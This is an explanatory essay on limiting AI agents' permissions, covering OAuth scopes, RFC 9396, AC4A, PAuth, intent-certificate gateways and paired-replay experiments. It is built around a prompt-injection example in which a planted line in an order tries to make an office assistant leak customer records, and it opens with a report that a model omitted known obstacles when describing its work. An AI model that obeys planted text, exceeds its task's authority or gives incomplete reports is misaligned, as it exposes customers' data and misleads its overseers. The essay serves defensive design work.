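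OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is another reason not to treat an agent's description of its own actions as proof of their purpose. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI cut off its most capable systems' internet access before it resumed training them after a pause, so it did not rely on instructions alone.

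### Splitting the assistant up

If the trouble comes from putting three permissions in one program, the company could separate them again by running a drafting agent, a query agent and a sending agent, each with its own token. The planted line would then reach the query agent, which cannot send mail.

That improves security, but it doesn't restore the old link between identity and purpose. The query agent would still read customer records for every reason the company has. Its identity would show only that it makes queries, which the scope `customers.read` already showed.

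Splitting the assistant by job works better. One agent could handle replies about late orders, with permission to query and draft but not to send. Another could send delivery notices, using fixed wording and the address on the order. Each agent's identity would then imply a purpose, as the calendar application's did. If the employee chooses the agent, her choice is also evidence of what she wants, much like pressing the camera button in Roesner and colleagues' design. Splitting suits frequent tasks that somebody can define in advance, but it is much less useful for the unusual requests that lead a company to want a general assistant.

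The company would probably add a coordinator so that the employee can type any request in one place. The coordinator is another model that divides the work among the agents and passes results between them. Auth0 notes that agents increasingly start sub-agents, so one request can spread through many contexts. Even if the coordinator holds no permissions, it can get a record from the query agent and hand it to the sending agent, and the record then leaves the company just as before. Each agent has used only its own permission, but the coordinator has made all seven combinations available again.

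The planted line can reach the sending agent by the same route, inside the query agent's answer. The sending agent is then in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler, because it uses its own authority on a target that somebody else has chosen.

Whether splitting helps therefore depends on what the agents can pass to one another. The planted line can't get through if the query agent can return only an order number, a status and a date, but it may if the agent can return free text. Roy considers a similar arrangement for his solver, in which a second user account holds the protected files and builds the program on request. The agent can say which version of its code to build, and a filter limits the reply. If the reply is only "pass" or "fail", the agent can't correct its mistakes, but an error message may quote a line from a protected file. Roy regards the filter as the actual security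 control, and limiting the query agent's answer to three fields would serve the same purpose. That limit would also exclude the warehouse's explanation of why Dana's order is late.

Tran and colleagues would check the messages instead of fixing their format. In their design a separate component sits beside each agent and intercepts everything it sends to tools or to other agents. The component can allow a message, remove part of it, refuse it or ask the user. By default an agent can send a user's data nowhere. To send any, it needs a permission that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose, and the agents can't issue these permissions themselves. This addresses the coordinator directly, because a permission to give an order date to the drafting agent would not cover giving a whole record to the sending agent. The authors offer it as a reference design and leave open how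 detailed such permissions should be. Somebody would also have to know the purpose of the task in order to issue the right ones. (Limits that follow an agent's calls across a whole session are a related approach.)

### Existing OAuth tools, used strictly

Much of the danger comes from how companies use OAuth, and they could avoid a good part of it by applying existing standards more strictly. Auth0, which sells identity services, says that session tokens, service accounts and OAuth scopes "can work well" for agents when companies combine them with strict scoping and runtime checks.

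Auth0 recommends an arrangement in which the model never holds a credential. A separate component keeps the long-lived credentials and obtains a new token for each operation through token exchange, an OAuth extension that trades one token for another. The new token carries only the permissions the operation needs and expires within minutes. Before requesting it, the component checks the company's policy. In Auth0's example, a support agent with a $50 refund limit attempts a $75 refund, so the check fails and the system asks a person. Under another standard for such cases, the system sends an approval request to the user's phone, and the agent receives a token only if the user agrees.

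For the Dana task, the assistant could hold a token for `mail.draft` and `customers.read` that expires after a few minutes. The planted line could still mislead the model, but a request to send the customer list would fail because the token would lack `mail.send`. A company could build a system today that issues new permissions for each operation, and Tran and colleagues' criticism of fixed permissions applies much less to such a system.

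But OAuth doesn't determine which permissions the token should contain. If the model chooses them from the employee's request, the planted line can influence the choice. An administrator can set permissions in advance for recurring tasks, but not for whatever the employee types next. Approving each token by hand risks the consent fatigue that NIST describes. Auth0 acknowledges that the designers of these tools did not have autonomous, multi-step work in mind, and Kolhe notes that the check on who will see an agent's output comes after OAuth has finished.

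Giving a token a short life doesn't narrow its scope, either. For the five minutes the token lasts, `customers.read` still covers every customer, not just Dana.

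## Can finer-grained scopes describe a task?

A company worried that `customers.read` covers every customer could define a scope that covers only Dana's record. It could also split `mail.send` into one scope for colleagues and another for outsiders. How well this works depends on how precisely a permission can describe what a task needs.

A scope names an *action type*, such as "transfer money", but an agent sends a *concrete call* with the details filled in, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A permission can narrow the action type by limiting first the resource (only Dana's record) and then the remaining arguments, such as an amount or a recipient. A task usually needs several concrete calls, and some depend on the results of others.

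### A structured request in place of a name

OAuth already has a way to state limits on resources and arguments. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define Rich Authorization Requests, an extension for cases that an ordinary scope can't express. A scope is adequate for reading somebody's profile, they explain, but not for transferring 45 euros to one particular merchant. The extension adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds a structured description of the access that the client wants. A request for that payment could look like this:

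```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "45.00" },
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" }
}
```

The authorization server shows the user these details for consent, so she approves this payment rather than payments in general. It then puts the details in the access token, or returns them when the resource server queries it about the token. The bank can compare the payment request with the details and refuse it if the amount or payee differs.

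Only the `type` field is required. Each API defines its own types, and the type determines which other fields may appear. The standard suggests some common fields, including ones for actions, kinds of data and the identifier of a specific resource. An authorization server must reject any type or field that it doesn't recognise.

A client that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" in one object requests all four combinations. If it only needs to read contacts and write photos, it has to send two separate objects.

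The Dana task would also take two objects, one to read her record and one to create a draft addressed to her. If the company has four customers called Dana, the employee could choose the right one on the consent screen, because the standard lets the authorization server fill in missing details during consent. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client asks for a medical record without knowing its number, and the user selects the record. The employee couldn't select the late order so easily, because the screen would have to show her Dana's orders and she would be doing part of the assistant's job.

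The standard provides a structure for requests but leaves their meaning to each API, so two mail systems may describe the same draft in different ways. No standard method exists for telling whether one request covers more access than another, because write access includes read access in some APIs and not in others. An authorization server therefore needs separate rules for each type before it can confirm that a new request only narrows an earlier approval.

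Somebody also has to turn the employee's sentence into these fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that researchers have not settled how to represent a task's scope in a form that machines can apply and users can understand.

### Granting part of an application's data

Rich Authorization Requests leave open how an application should divide up its data. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes a general method in which the application's developers arrange its resources in a tree. A calendar's tree might have years at the top, then months, then days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, for example read access to `Year(2026)::Month(June)`. It covers everything beneath that place, in this case every day in June 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)`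 means January of every year.

When the agent makes a call, AC4A checks it in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the application acts on it.
2. It passes the call's name and arguments to a *permission function*, written by the application's developers, which returns the permissions that the call needs. A request to list events from 1 to 30 June 2026 needs read access to June 2026.
3. It subtracts the permissions that the user has granted from those that the call needs.
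4. If nothing remains, the call proceeds. Otherwise the agent receives an error, and the user can see which permission is missing.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this with an agent that books a flight. After the user granted read access to their calendar for June, AC4A blocked requests to read July and to create an event on 29 June. The agent could look at flights but couldn't book one until the user granted permission for that flight. It then needed further permission to read the credit card.

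The same permissions also worked for an agent that used the websites through a browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent saw them. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves to show that the checks worked, and they don't report how often the system makes mistakes in ordinary use.

In the office, a tree of customers and their orders would let the company give the agent access to Dana's record alone. A tree is less suitable for limiting amounts. To allow only purchases under $200, the developers would have to create a separate entry for "checkout under $200", although Sharma and Grossman plan to add numerical conditions.

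Permissions in AC4A also last until somebody removes them. If a user grants write access to a date so that the agent can move one meeting, the agent can later delete another meeting on that date. New features can widen an existing permission too. If the calendar's developers add working hours beneath each day, anyone with permission for the day automatically gets access to them.

The protection depends on the permission function being correct. If the function lists only January for a call that also returns events from early February, AC4A will let the agent see those events too. Sharma and Grossman regard writing and maintaining these functions, and the similar files for web pages, as the system's main practical limitation.

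AC4A doesn't determine which permissions a task needs. The user can choose them by hand or have a language model suggest them. One setting lets the model grant any missing permissions without asking the user, but the paper states that this setting is not secure.

### Ten thousand ways to transfer money

Suppose a bank tries to describe transfers with named scopes alone. A customer might pay any of 200 recipients, and the bank divides amounts into 50 bands. It needs a scope for every combination:

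200 recipients × 50 amount bands = 10,000 scopes

If the customer has four accounts to pay from, the number rises to 40,000. Each new argument multiplies the total by the number of values the bank wants to distinguish. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the *Beyond OAuth* paper, uses this growth to argue that finer scopes are impractical. Bands are also imprecise. With bands $20 wide, the scope for $100 to $119.99 permits $101 as well as $100.

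This argument is convincing against named scopes but not against Rich Authorization Requests. In those requests, the client fills in the recipient and the amount as fields, so the bank needs only one type for all 10,000 combinations.

A harder case is an instruction such as "pay a quarter of my Citi credit card balance from my Chase account". When the user types it, nobody has looked up the balance. If the balance turns out to be $400, the payment should be $100, but no ordinary permission can contain that number in advance. The bank's options are:

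| Permission | When the user can approve it | $100 to Citi | $101 to Citi | $100 to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | At the start | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| To Citi, up to $500 | At the start | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| To Citi, $100 to $119.99 | At the start, if she guesses the band | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| To Citi, exactly $100 | After the agent reads the balance | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

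Only the exact permission blocks $101, and the agent has to interrupt the user to get it. Sharma and colleagues argue that using structured requests for a task with many steps amounts to confirming every call. The user then has to check figures she never asked to see, such as the balance and the result of the division, which makes consent fatigue likely again.

### Deriving the expected call from the task

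PAuth is designed to let the user approve an exact limit before anyone knows the balance. She approves the text of the task. Each server then works out which call the task should produce and compares the agent's actual call with it.

The description of the expected call is called a *slice*. It contains formulas where a normal call would contain values. Chase's slice for the credit card payment is:

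`Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID) / 4)`

To apply the formula, Chase needs a balance it can trust, but the agent may lie or be mistaken about the balance. Citi therefore returns the balance in an *envelope*, which combines a value with a record of the calculation that produced it. Citi signs the envelope, so the agent can carry it to Chase but can't alter it undetected.

With a balance of $400, the whole process runs as follows:

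1. The user signs the text of the task, which prevents the agent from changing it. A proxy sends the text to the servers, with descriptions of the available tools.
2. At Chase, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has no access to web pages or other outside data, so a planted line can't reach it that way.
3. Ordinary software discards the parts of the program that don't affect the transfer. What remains becomes Chase's slice, and the software converts it into rules. Citi derives its own slice separately.
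4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 400 in a signed envelope.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi and attaches the envelope.
6. Chase verifies Citi's signature, puts 400 into the formula and gets 400 ÷ 4 = 100. The amount and the recipient both match, so the transfer goes through.

If the agent requests $101, Chase still calculates $100 and finds a mismatch. A transfer of $100 to anyone other than Citi also fails the comparison. The agent can't justify $101 by claiming the balance was $404, because it would need an envelope with Citi's signature on that figure. Chase doesn't need to know whether an attack or a mistake caused the wrong request.

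When there is a mismatch, Chase asks the user a specific question, such as whether she wants to transfer $101 to Citi, instead of refusing outright. With an OAuth consent screen, she would decide only whether the agent may make transfers.

Slices can also contain conditions. In one test task, a user wants the cheapest item in a shop, if it costs no more than $80. The bank's slice allows the payment only if the shop's signed envelopes show that the item was within the budget and that the agent had added it to the cart. The amount must equal the cart total. A permission with a fixed amount couldn't express this, because neither the item nor its price appears in the user's request.

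The method works less well for a value that has no formula, such as the recipient when a task sends a report to "the third email address" in a contacts file. The mail server can't derive that address from the task, so the slice contains a placeholder that matches no actual value, and the server prompts the user. The agent can avoid the interruption by looking up the address first, adding it to the task and having the user confirm the new wording.

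Dana's reply would have the same problem. A language model composes the message body, so the mail system can't calculate it in advance. Under PAuth's rule, the mail system would ask the employee to approve the draft, which serves little purpose because she will read it anyway. The design seems better suited to payments and bookings than to writing.

### What the benchmark tested

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, travel, shopping, workplace messaging and office work. Most of the tasks came from AgentDojo, a test environment for agent security. The researchers also made 634 calls that did not belong to the tasks. Some changed an amount or a recipient, some used an unnecessary tool, and others skipped a condition such as the budget check.

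| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Off-task calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to be fully specific | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" here means that PAuth prompted the user about the call. A wrong payment can therefore still go through if she approves it, and the benchmark didn't test how people respond to these prompts.

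The two versions of the tasks show how much the perfect score depends on wording. One original task is to check and update next month's rent payment. The rewritten version identifies the scheduled payment and gives the new amount, 1,200. Someone has to find that amount before PAuth can authorize the change without a question. Sharma and colleagues expect agents to find such details before submitting a task, and consider the 29 interruptions correct because those requests were incomplete.

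Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, so approving every call by hand would have been tedious. PAuth gave the same results in AgentDojo and in OpenClaw, a separate agent program where the servers exchanged signed envelopes over a network. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the language model, and each server's translation is a separate cost.

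Many of the 634 blocked calls only confirm that the software works as designed, because once a server has a correct slice, exact comparison will always catch a changed amount. The 100 completed tasks are better evidence about the translation step, but they are few and unusually clear. Even if they were a random sample of real tasks, 100 successes out of 100 would be consistent with a failure rate of about 3 per cent.

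### What PAuth takes for granted

The design assumes the task is unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem for other tools to solve. Surapani and colleagues object that dividing a task into slices can itself be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt might lead to a request for a wider slice than the user intended.

Every participating server also needs a language model that translates the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that mistakes will usually be harmless, since a wrong rule is unlikely to match the exact amount and account number an attacker wants. They expect that, at worst, the user will have to answer an unnecessary question. This argument is reasonable for random mistakes, but a translation can also permit more than the task requires.

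One of their examples seems to have this fault. A user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The resulting slice searches the ten most recent transactions for the first incoming payment of 10.00 and authorizes a refund to whoever sent it. It doesn't check that the sender is the friend. If a stranger had also paid the user 10.00, the bank could approve a refund to the stranger, and every signature would be valid. Two of the researchers had inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful.

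The servers must also receive the task. If somebody asks an agent to pay a clinic's bill and then write to her brother about the diagnosis, the bank receives the whole request. Chase also learns the Citi balance, which it needs to check the division. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a server that can't read the task would have to rely on the agent's description of it. This disclosure would matter less in the office example if the company ran both the mail system and the customer database.

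Finally, each server must report its own data accurately. An envelope proves that Citi supplied the balance, but not that it is correct. The same applies to an office database that lets customers edit their contact details. If an attacker gets into Dana's account and changes her email address, the database will sign the false address. The balance may also change between the lookup and the payment, a problem the researchers leave to the banks.

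Companies can adopt PAuth at different times. An organisation can run a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens, makes the comparison itself and forwards approved calls as ordinary OAuth requests. The websites need no changes, but the protection is only as good as the proxy.

### Richer requests may be enough

Sharma and colleagues consider the mismatch between OAuth and agents structural. They think finer permissions won't fix it, because servers need to confirm that the agent is carrying out the task faithfully. Existing extensions such as Rich Authorization Requests have no way to represent a task that spans several calls, and they require every value to be known at approval.

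The second objection is less fundamental than it sounds, because *RFC 9396* lets each API decide what its types contain. A bank could define a field for "a quarter of the Citi balance". The bank would then need a reliable way to obtain that balance, which the envelopes provide. PAuth's more important contribution may therefore be its evidence of where a value came from, and a future OAuth extension could conceivably use the same idea.

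PAuth also addresses a trade-off that Surapani and colleagues describe, in which a check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision than a check at the resource. PAuth gives the resource server the missing information, but this means disclosing the task and running a model at every server. Surapani and colleagues favour several layers of checks, each of which handles the part it has information about.

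Simple limits can already prevent a great deal of harm. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured this with 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each one, text that the agent retrieved contained an instruction to do something outside the user's task. After a model chose a call, Hagverdiyev submitted the same call under a broad token and under three stricter arrangements. All three allowed only listed actions on listed resources. One also tied the token to its rightful holder, and another used a separate policy engine.

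After seeing the planted text, five small language models made nearly 6,400 decisions, of which 2,054 were outside the task. The broad token let 1,649 of those calls run. The stricter arrangements let none of them run and refused no call that the task permitted. The policy engine and the protection against stolen tokens prevented no further harm in this test, so the list of actions and resources was enough by itself.

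Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero is the expected result when a server enforces such a list correctly. Hagverdiyev also supplied the right list for every scenario, whereas a company would have to produce one for each new request. The models were small enough to run locally, and larger ones may obey planted text at a different rate.

The lists also can't prevent misuse of a permitted action. In an early trial, a model made the same legitimate payment twice, and the scope allowed both payments because it didn't limit repetition. A server could prevent this by counting payments, but a list of actions and resources doesn't include a count.

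For many tasks, a richer request and a sensible policy would be good enough. If the user wants to pay Bob $100, she has already stated the recipient and the amount, so PAuth's formulas add little. Even if she wants to pay a quarter of an unknown balance, the bank could fix the recipient as Citi and set a limit of $150. If the balance were $400, the correct payment would be $100, so the worst single mistake would overpay the user's own credit card by $50, and a thief would gain nothing. PAuth has a clearer advantage when the exact amount matters, or when the recipient also depends on an earlier result.

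The Dana task doesn't need formulas either. Limits on the record and the recipient would be enough, although the employee would still have to check the draft for private details, such as the warehouse note, before sending it.

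## How does stated intent become a ceiling, and what does the ceiling guarantee?

A ceiling for the Dana task would let the assistant read her record, find the late order and save one draft addressed to her. The company could write those limits by hand, but the employee's next request will need different ones. A practical system has to derive the limits from each request and reduce the harm if it derives them wrongly.

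### The narrowing rule

Most designs protect against bad derivations with a rule that a task can remove authority but never add it. The assistant's authority for a task is the overlap of two sets:

authority for the task = static authority ∩ authority that the task justifies

The assistant can make a call only if the request justifies it and the token allows it. The Dana request justifies a draft to Dana and the token allows drafts, so the assistant can save one. The token also allows mail to any address, but the request doesn't justify sending it, so the assistant can't. If the employee asks for a refund for Dana, the request justifies one, but the token has no scope for refunds, so the assistant can't issue it.

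The overlap can never exceed the static authority, so misinterpreting her message can't give the assistant new powers. If the component that interprets the message wrongly marks every power as justified by the task, the overlap is the whole static authority. The assistant had that authority before anyone added the rule, so the rule provides no extra protection in this case. If the component marks no powers as justified, the assistant can't do its work.

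Cloud services already work this way. On Amazon Web Services, a program can take on a role and receive temporary credentials for it. If it also supplies a session policy, the session has only the permissions that appear in both that policy and the role's policy, according to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. Someone still has to write the session policy, and for a general assistant it would have to be derived from a sentence stating the intent.

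Several recent designs apply the rule to such sentences. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes short-lived leases that can only narrow the user's authority, and a deterministic checker that validates them before any side effect occurs. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a system called SARA builds a contract from the original request and treats it as the upper limit for the whole task. Information the agent finds later can fill in the contract's details but can't add to it. This helps with Dana's order because nobody knows the order number when the employee types her request. The contract can cover "Dana's late order" and let the database supply the number, without letting a line in the order's notes add a new recipient.

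### From a message to a certificate

Zhu and Wang's design is the most useful to follow closely, because they tested it with certificates that real models wrote. Zhu and Wang put a gateway between the agent and the company's systems. It adds a check on intent to OpenPort, their earlier gateway, which enforces scopes and company policy and saves risky changes as drafts for a person to review. A request goes through six steps:

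1. The gateway takes the authenticated user's message. It leaves out attachments, web pages, tool results, the assistant's earlier answers and its long-term memory. The agent may use these to plan, but they can't contribute to the certificate.
2. A classifier interprets the message. It can be a set of rules, a language model or a mixture of the two. The gateway records the interpretation as an *intent certificate*.
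3. The gateway removes every tool that the certificate doesn't justify from the list that the model sees.
4. The model proposes a call.
5. The gateway checks that the token and company policy allow the call, that the certificate is still valid, and that the call's arguments and expected effect are within the certificate's limits.
6. The gateway executes the call, holds it for review, asks the user to clarify, or refuses.

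For the Dana task, a faithful certificate might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Allowed action classes | Read, create |
| Denied action classes | Update, delete, export, send on the user's behalf, administer |
| Resource limits | Dana's record and her orders |
| Effect limits | One draft, addressed to Dana |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Most permissive outcome | Save as a draft |
| Expiry | After five minutes, or once the draft exists |

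The certificate also contains a fingerprint of the employee's message and identifies the user and the application, so the agent can't reuse it for somebody else's request.

The confidence score determines only how cautiously the gateway acts, not whether a certificate is correct. Low confidence leads to a question for the user, and medium confidence leads to a draft or a preview of the change. The gateway executes a call immediately only if confidence is high and the risk is low.

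When the assistant opens Dana's order, the planted line can still influence the model. If the model tries to read other customers' records, the gateway refuses because they are outside the resource limits. The mail-sending tool is no longer on the model's list, and the gateway refuses the call if the model names it anyway. A draft to an outside address breaks the effect limits. But the line could still lead the model to draft a reply promising Dana a free replacement, and the gateway would allow it because the draft uses the permitted action, record and recipient. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that attacks on details inside the permitted limits need other defences, such as tracking where each value came from.

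Because the certificate depends only on the user's message, the planted line has no direct way to widen it. *PACE* (2026) also compiles each capability only from the trusted request, so text from the model can't create or widen one. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. A language model proposes the ceiling after seeing the request and the names of the project's files, and ordinary code locks it before the agent reads any file's contents. Keeping trusted and untrusted text separate is harder if the employee pastes Dana's email into her own request, since the trusted message then includes an outsider's text.

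### Hiding tools and checking calls

The gateway both hides tools and checks calls because each step catches something different. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50. The tool for creating entries has to be visible, so hiding tools can't prevent the model from entering 2,350. The gateway catches that mistake when it compares the amount with the certificate.

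In a small test with 12 tasks, 7 of them attacks or ambiguous requests, hiding tools alone still let two unsafe calls run. Checking calls alone stopped all of them, but it left 33 high-risk tools in view that the tasks didn't justify. That exposure matters because models tend to use what they can see. Zhu and Wang gave three language models 54 attack tasks each, first with the full list of tools and then with a filtered one:

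| Model | Unsafe proposals, full list | Unsafe proposals, filtered list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 70% |

Filtering reduced the number of unsafe proposals, but many remained. Adding the check on calls brought the number accepted to zero in this test.

### Two guarantees with different conditions

The design guarantees that no call exceeds the agent's static authority (the *static guarantee*) and that no executed call exceeds what the user asked for (the *request guarantee*).

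The static guarantee follows from how the gateway combines its checks:

accepted call = static check passes AND certificate is valid AND call fits the certificate

If the static check fails, the whole expression is false, whatever the certificate contains. Similarly, the gateway builds the list of tools by starting with those that static policy allows and only removing some, so it can't reveal a forbidden one. Both results hold even if an attacker controls the classifier. But they require every call to go through the gateway, and they don't cover anything the static policy wrongly allows.

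Zhu and Wang also show that the gateway never immediately executes a call if it is high-risk, confidence is too low, or the gateway can't put a limit on the call's effect. This guarantee follows from the rules for handling such calls, but it depends on the system recognising the risk.

The request guarantee needs two further conditions. The certificate has to be *faithful*, meaning that it allows nothing the request doesn't allow. Its permitted action classes must be among those the user asked for, it must deny everything the request rules out, and its limits must be at least as tight as the request's. The gateway's estimate of each call's effect also has to be *sound*, so that the tool never does more than the gateway expected. With both conditions in place, the argument is short:

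1. The gateway executes a call only if its arguments and estimated effect fit the certificate.
2. Anything that fits a faithful certificate also fits the request.
3. The real effect is no larger than the estimate.
4. A limit that permits an effect also permits any smaller one, so the real effect fits the request.

To test whether a certificate is faithful, someone has to write down what the request permits without looking at the certificate. The gateway can't do this, because it would need a reliable interpretation of the request, which the certificate is supposed to supply.

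### One over-broad certificate

Suppose the classifier correctly identifies the Dana task as reading and creating a draft, but sets the resource limit to "customer records" and leaves the recipient unrestricted. The assistant then opens the order, which contains the planted instruction to collect customer details for an outsider.

| Proposed call | Token allows it | Certificate allows it | Employee asked for it | Outcome |
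|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft to Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Read another customer's record | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Save a draft to an outsider | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Send a message | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Issue a refund | No | No | No | Refused |

The static guarantee holds throughout, because the gateway rejects everything the token forbids. The request guarantee fails twice, leaving the employee with a draft that contains another customer's details and is addressed to a stranger. The certificate still stops the assistant from sending it.

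### When a tool does more than its description

A faithful certificate isn't enough if the gateway's information about a tool is wrong. The company's lookup tool might return Dana's record and also report the query to an analytics firm. The gateway would then approve the call as a read of one record, even though it also discloses data to a third party.

In the Model Context Protocol, a tool comes with a description, but the protocol has no built-in way to check that the description matches the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with their descriptions and found inconsistencies in 9.93 per cent. It illustrates the problem with a weather tool that also stores the city a user asks about, updates the user's profile and reports the query for analytics.

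That figure overstates the threat to a ceiling. Most of the mismatches concerned a tool's purpose, and the most common problem was code that could do less than the description said. Such a tool can spoil a task, but it doesn't exceed a limit. Hidden functions and undeclared side effects are more dangerous. A small share of servers accounted for most of the problematic tools, so a company that vets its tools may face less risk. The percentage is also an estimate, because Shi and colleagues used a language model to make the comparisons.

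Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, explicit descriptions of what each tool may read, change and send, and to whom. A contract may let unauthorized behaviour through if it leaves out an effect, or block permitted work if it lists effects the tool cannot have. Companies would also have to keep the contracts current, because a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service without changing its name or arguments.

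Limits can also get lost between components that each work correctly. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the policy records both the summary and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that allows sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential and delivers the summary to Bob. Their condition for avoiding this is:

effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy permits

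Zhu and Wang's gateway can enforce the ceiling by checking every call against the certificate. If the assistant also had a token that worked directly with the mail system, it could bypass the gateway, and the certificate would not limit what it did there.

### How the certificates performed

Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway without a language model on 176 synthetic tasks, of which 102 were legitimate and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. They had written a correct certificate for each task. They counted a failure whenever an attack or ambiguous task left an unjustified high-risk tool visible or led the gateway to accept an unjustified call. OpenPort alone failed on all 74, and adding the certificates eliminated the failures.

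The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenPort doesn't change its list of tools for each request and so was bound to leave unjustified tools visible. No unsafe call ran to completion in either condition. The test mainly confirms that the gateway follows a correct certificate.

The end-to-end trials were harder because language models wrote the certificates and planned the calls. Three models each attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials. Of these, 108 were legitimate and 198 were attacks or ambiguous requests.

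| Model | Unsafe calls completed | Unsafe drafts accepted | Legitimate tasks that produced a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 of 66 | 16 of 66 (0.2424) | 9 of 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of 66 | 6 of 66 (0.0909) | 18 of 36 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0 of 66 | 18 of 66 (0.2727) | 9 of 36 |
| All three | 0 of 198 | 40 of 198 (0.2020) | 36 of 108 |

Zhu and Wang call the accepted drafts *unsafe accepted authority*. A draft hasn't taken effect yet, but it stays in the system, takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead that reviewer into approving it. In the Dana example, one careless click could send a draft addressed to an outsider.

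The first column shows that the system completed no harmful tasks, but it also completed none of the 108 legitimate tasks without a person's review. A gateway that never executed anything would have the same two scores. The ceiling wasn't the main reason so little useful work was completed. In 67 of the legitimate trials, the model produced a malformed call that no gateway could have executed properly. Another 36 ended as drafts, four ended with a question to the user, and one used an unknown type of action.

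The trials also don't show how much the certificates contributed to safety. OpenPort already saved risky changes as drafts, and Zhu and Wang didn't run the same models with OpenPort alone, so the results only support a claim about the combined system.

In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the call increased an amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of something new. A smaller trial, with tasks modelled on four existing benchmarks, had a similar pattern. The gateway accepted none of six attempts at ordinary prompt injection but all three attempts to inflate an amount. The models recognised the general kind of action more reliably than its exact limits.

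### The price of rejecting unsafe drafts

Zhu and Wang then tested whether stricter rules could remove the remaining unsafe drafts. They standardised the names that models had used for the same limit, such as "limit" and "itemLimit", and required certificates to contain limits that the gateway could enforce. They applied these rules to the records of the earlier trials instead of running the models again.

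| Rules | Unsafe drafts, of 198 | Useful drafts, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Original certificates | 40 | 36 |
| Stricter treatment of high-risk actions only | 40 | 36 |
| Enforceable limits required | 15 | 15 |
| Enforceable limits and standardised comparison | 0 | 15 |

Removing every unsafe draft also removed 21 of the 36 useful ones, so the share of legitimate tasks that produced anything fell from 33 per cent to 14 per cent. Requiring enforceable limits caused the whole loss. The standardised comparison then removed the last 15 unsafe drafts without losing another useful one. Treating high-risk actions more strictly made no difference, because every unsafe call had already ended as a draft.

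These figures are a rough estimate of the work lost. The researchers wrote the new rules after studying the failures, so the rules may fit those 40 cases better than future ones. In real use, a model might also recover some of the lost work by correcting a rejected certificate and trying again. All the results come from synthetic tasks whose correct limits the same researchers defined.

### Paired replay with a correct ceiling

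Each scenario in Hagverdiyev's experiment came with the right permissions, so nobody had to translate a request into them. Those permissions blocked every harmful call that a broad token let through, and the experiment's design makes it possible to attribute the difference to them.

The obvious way to compare two sets of permissions is to run an agent once under each. But a model may try to delete a file in one run and merely read it in the next. The second run would then look safer even if the permissions had nothing to do with it. Hagverdiyev avoided this with *paired replay*:

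1. The model receives the user's task and retrieves a document or message that contains a planted instruction.
2. The model chooses its next call. Hagverdiyev samples this choice once and freezes the action, the resource and the arguments.
3. The test environment returns to the same starting state, and the identical call goes to the service under each of four conditions.
4. If the service refuses, the model gets one chance to choose something else.

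| Condition | What the service checks |
|---|---|
| Broad bearer token | The token is genuine and current, with no limits on actions or resources |
| Scoped token | The token also lists the action and the resource |
| Scoped token with DPoP | The caller also proves that it holds a private key, so a stolen token is useless alone |
| Open Policy Agent | A separate program compares the call with the permitted actions and resources |

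In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of `report.txt`, and the retrieved text contained an instruction to delete the file. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, tried to delete it. The service deleted the file under the broad token and refused under the other three conditions. In another scenario, the task concerned `inventory.csv`, but the model tried to read `payroll.csv`. Reading was the permitted action, but the file was the wrong one. The same would be true if the office assistant opened another customer's record.

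Under the broad token, the share of decisions that led to harm ranged from 8.9 per cent for Qwen3 4B to 37.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Another 405 calls outside the task failed even with the broad token, including one in which the model requested a calendar that didn't exist. Without the broad-token comparison, the scoped permissions would have appeared to prevent harm by stopping calls that were harmless anyway.

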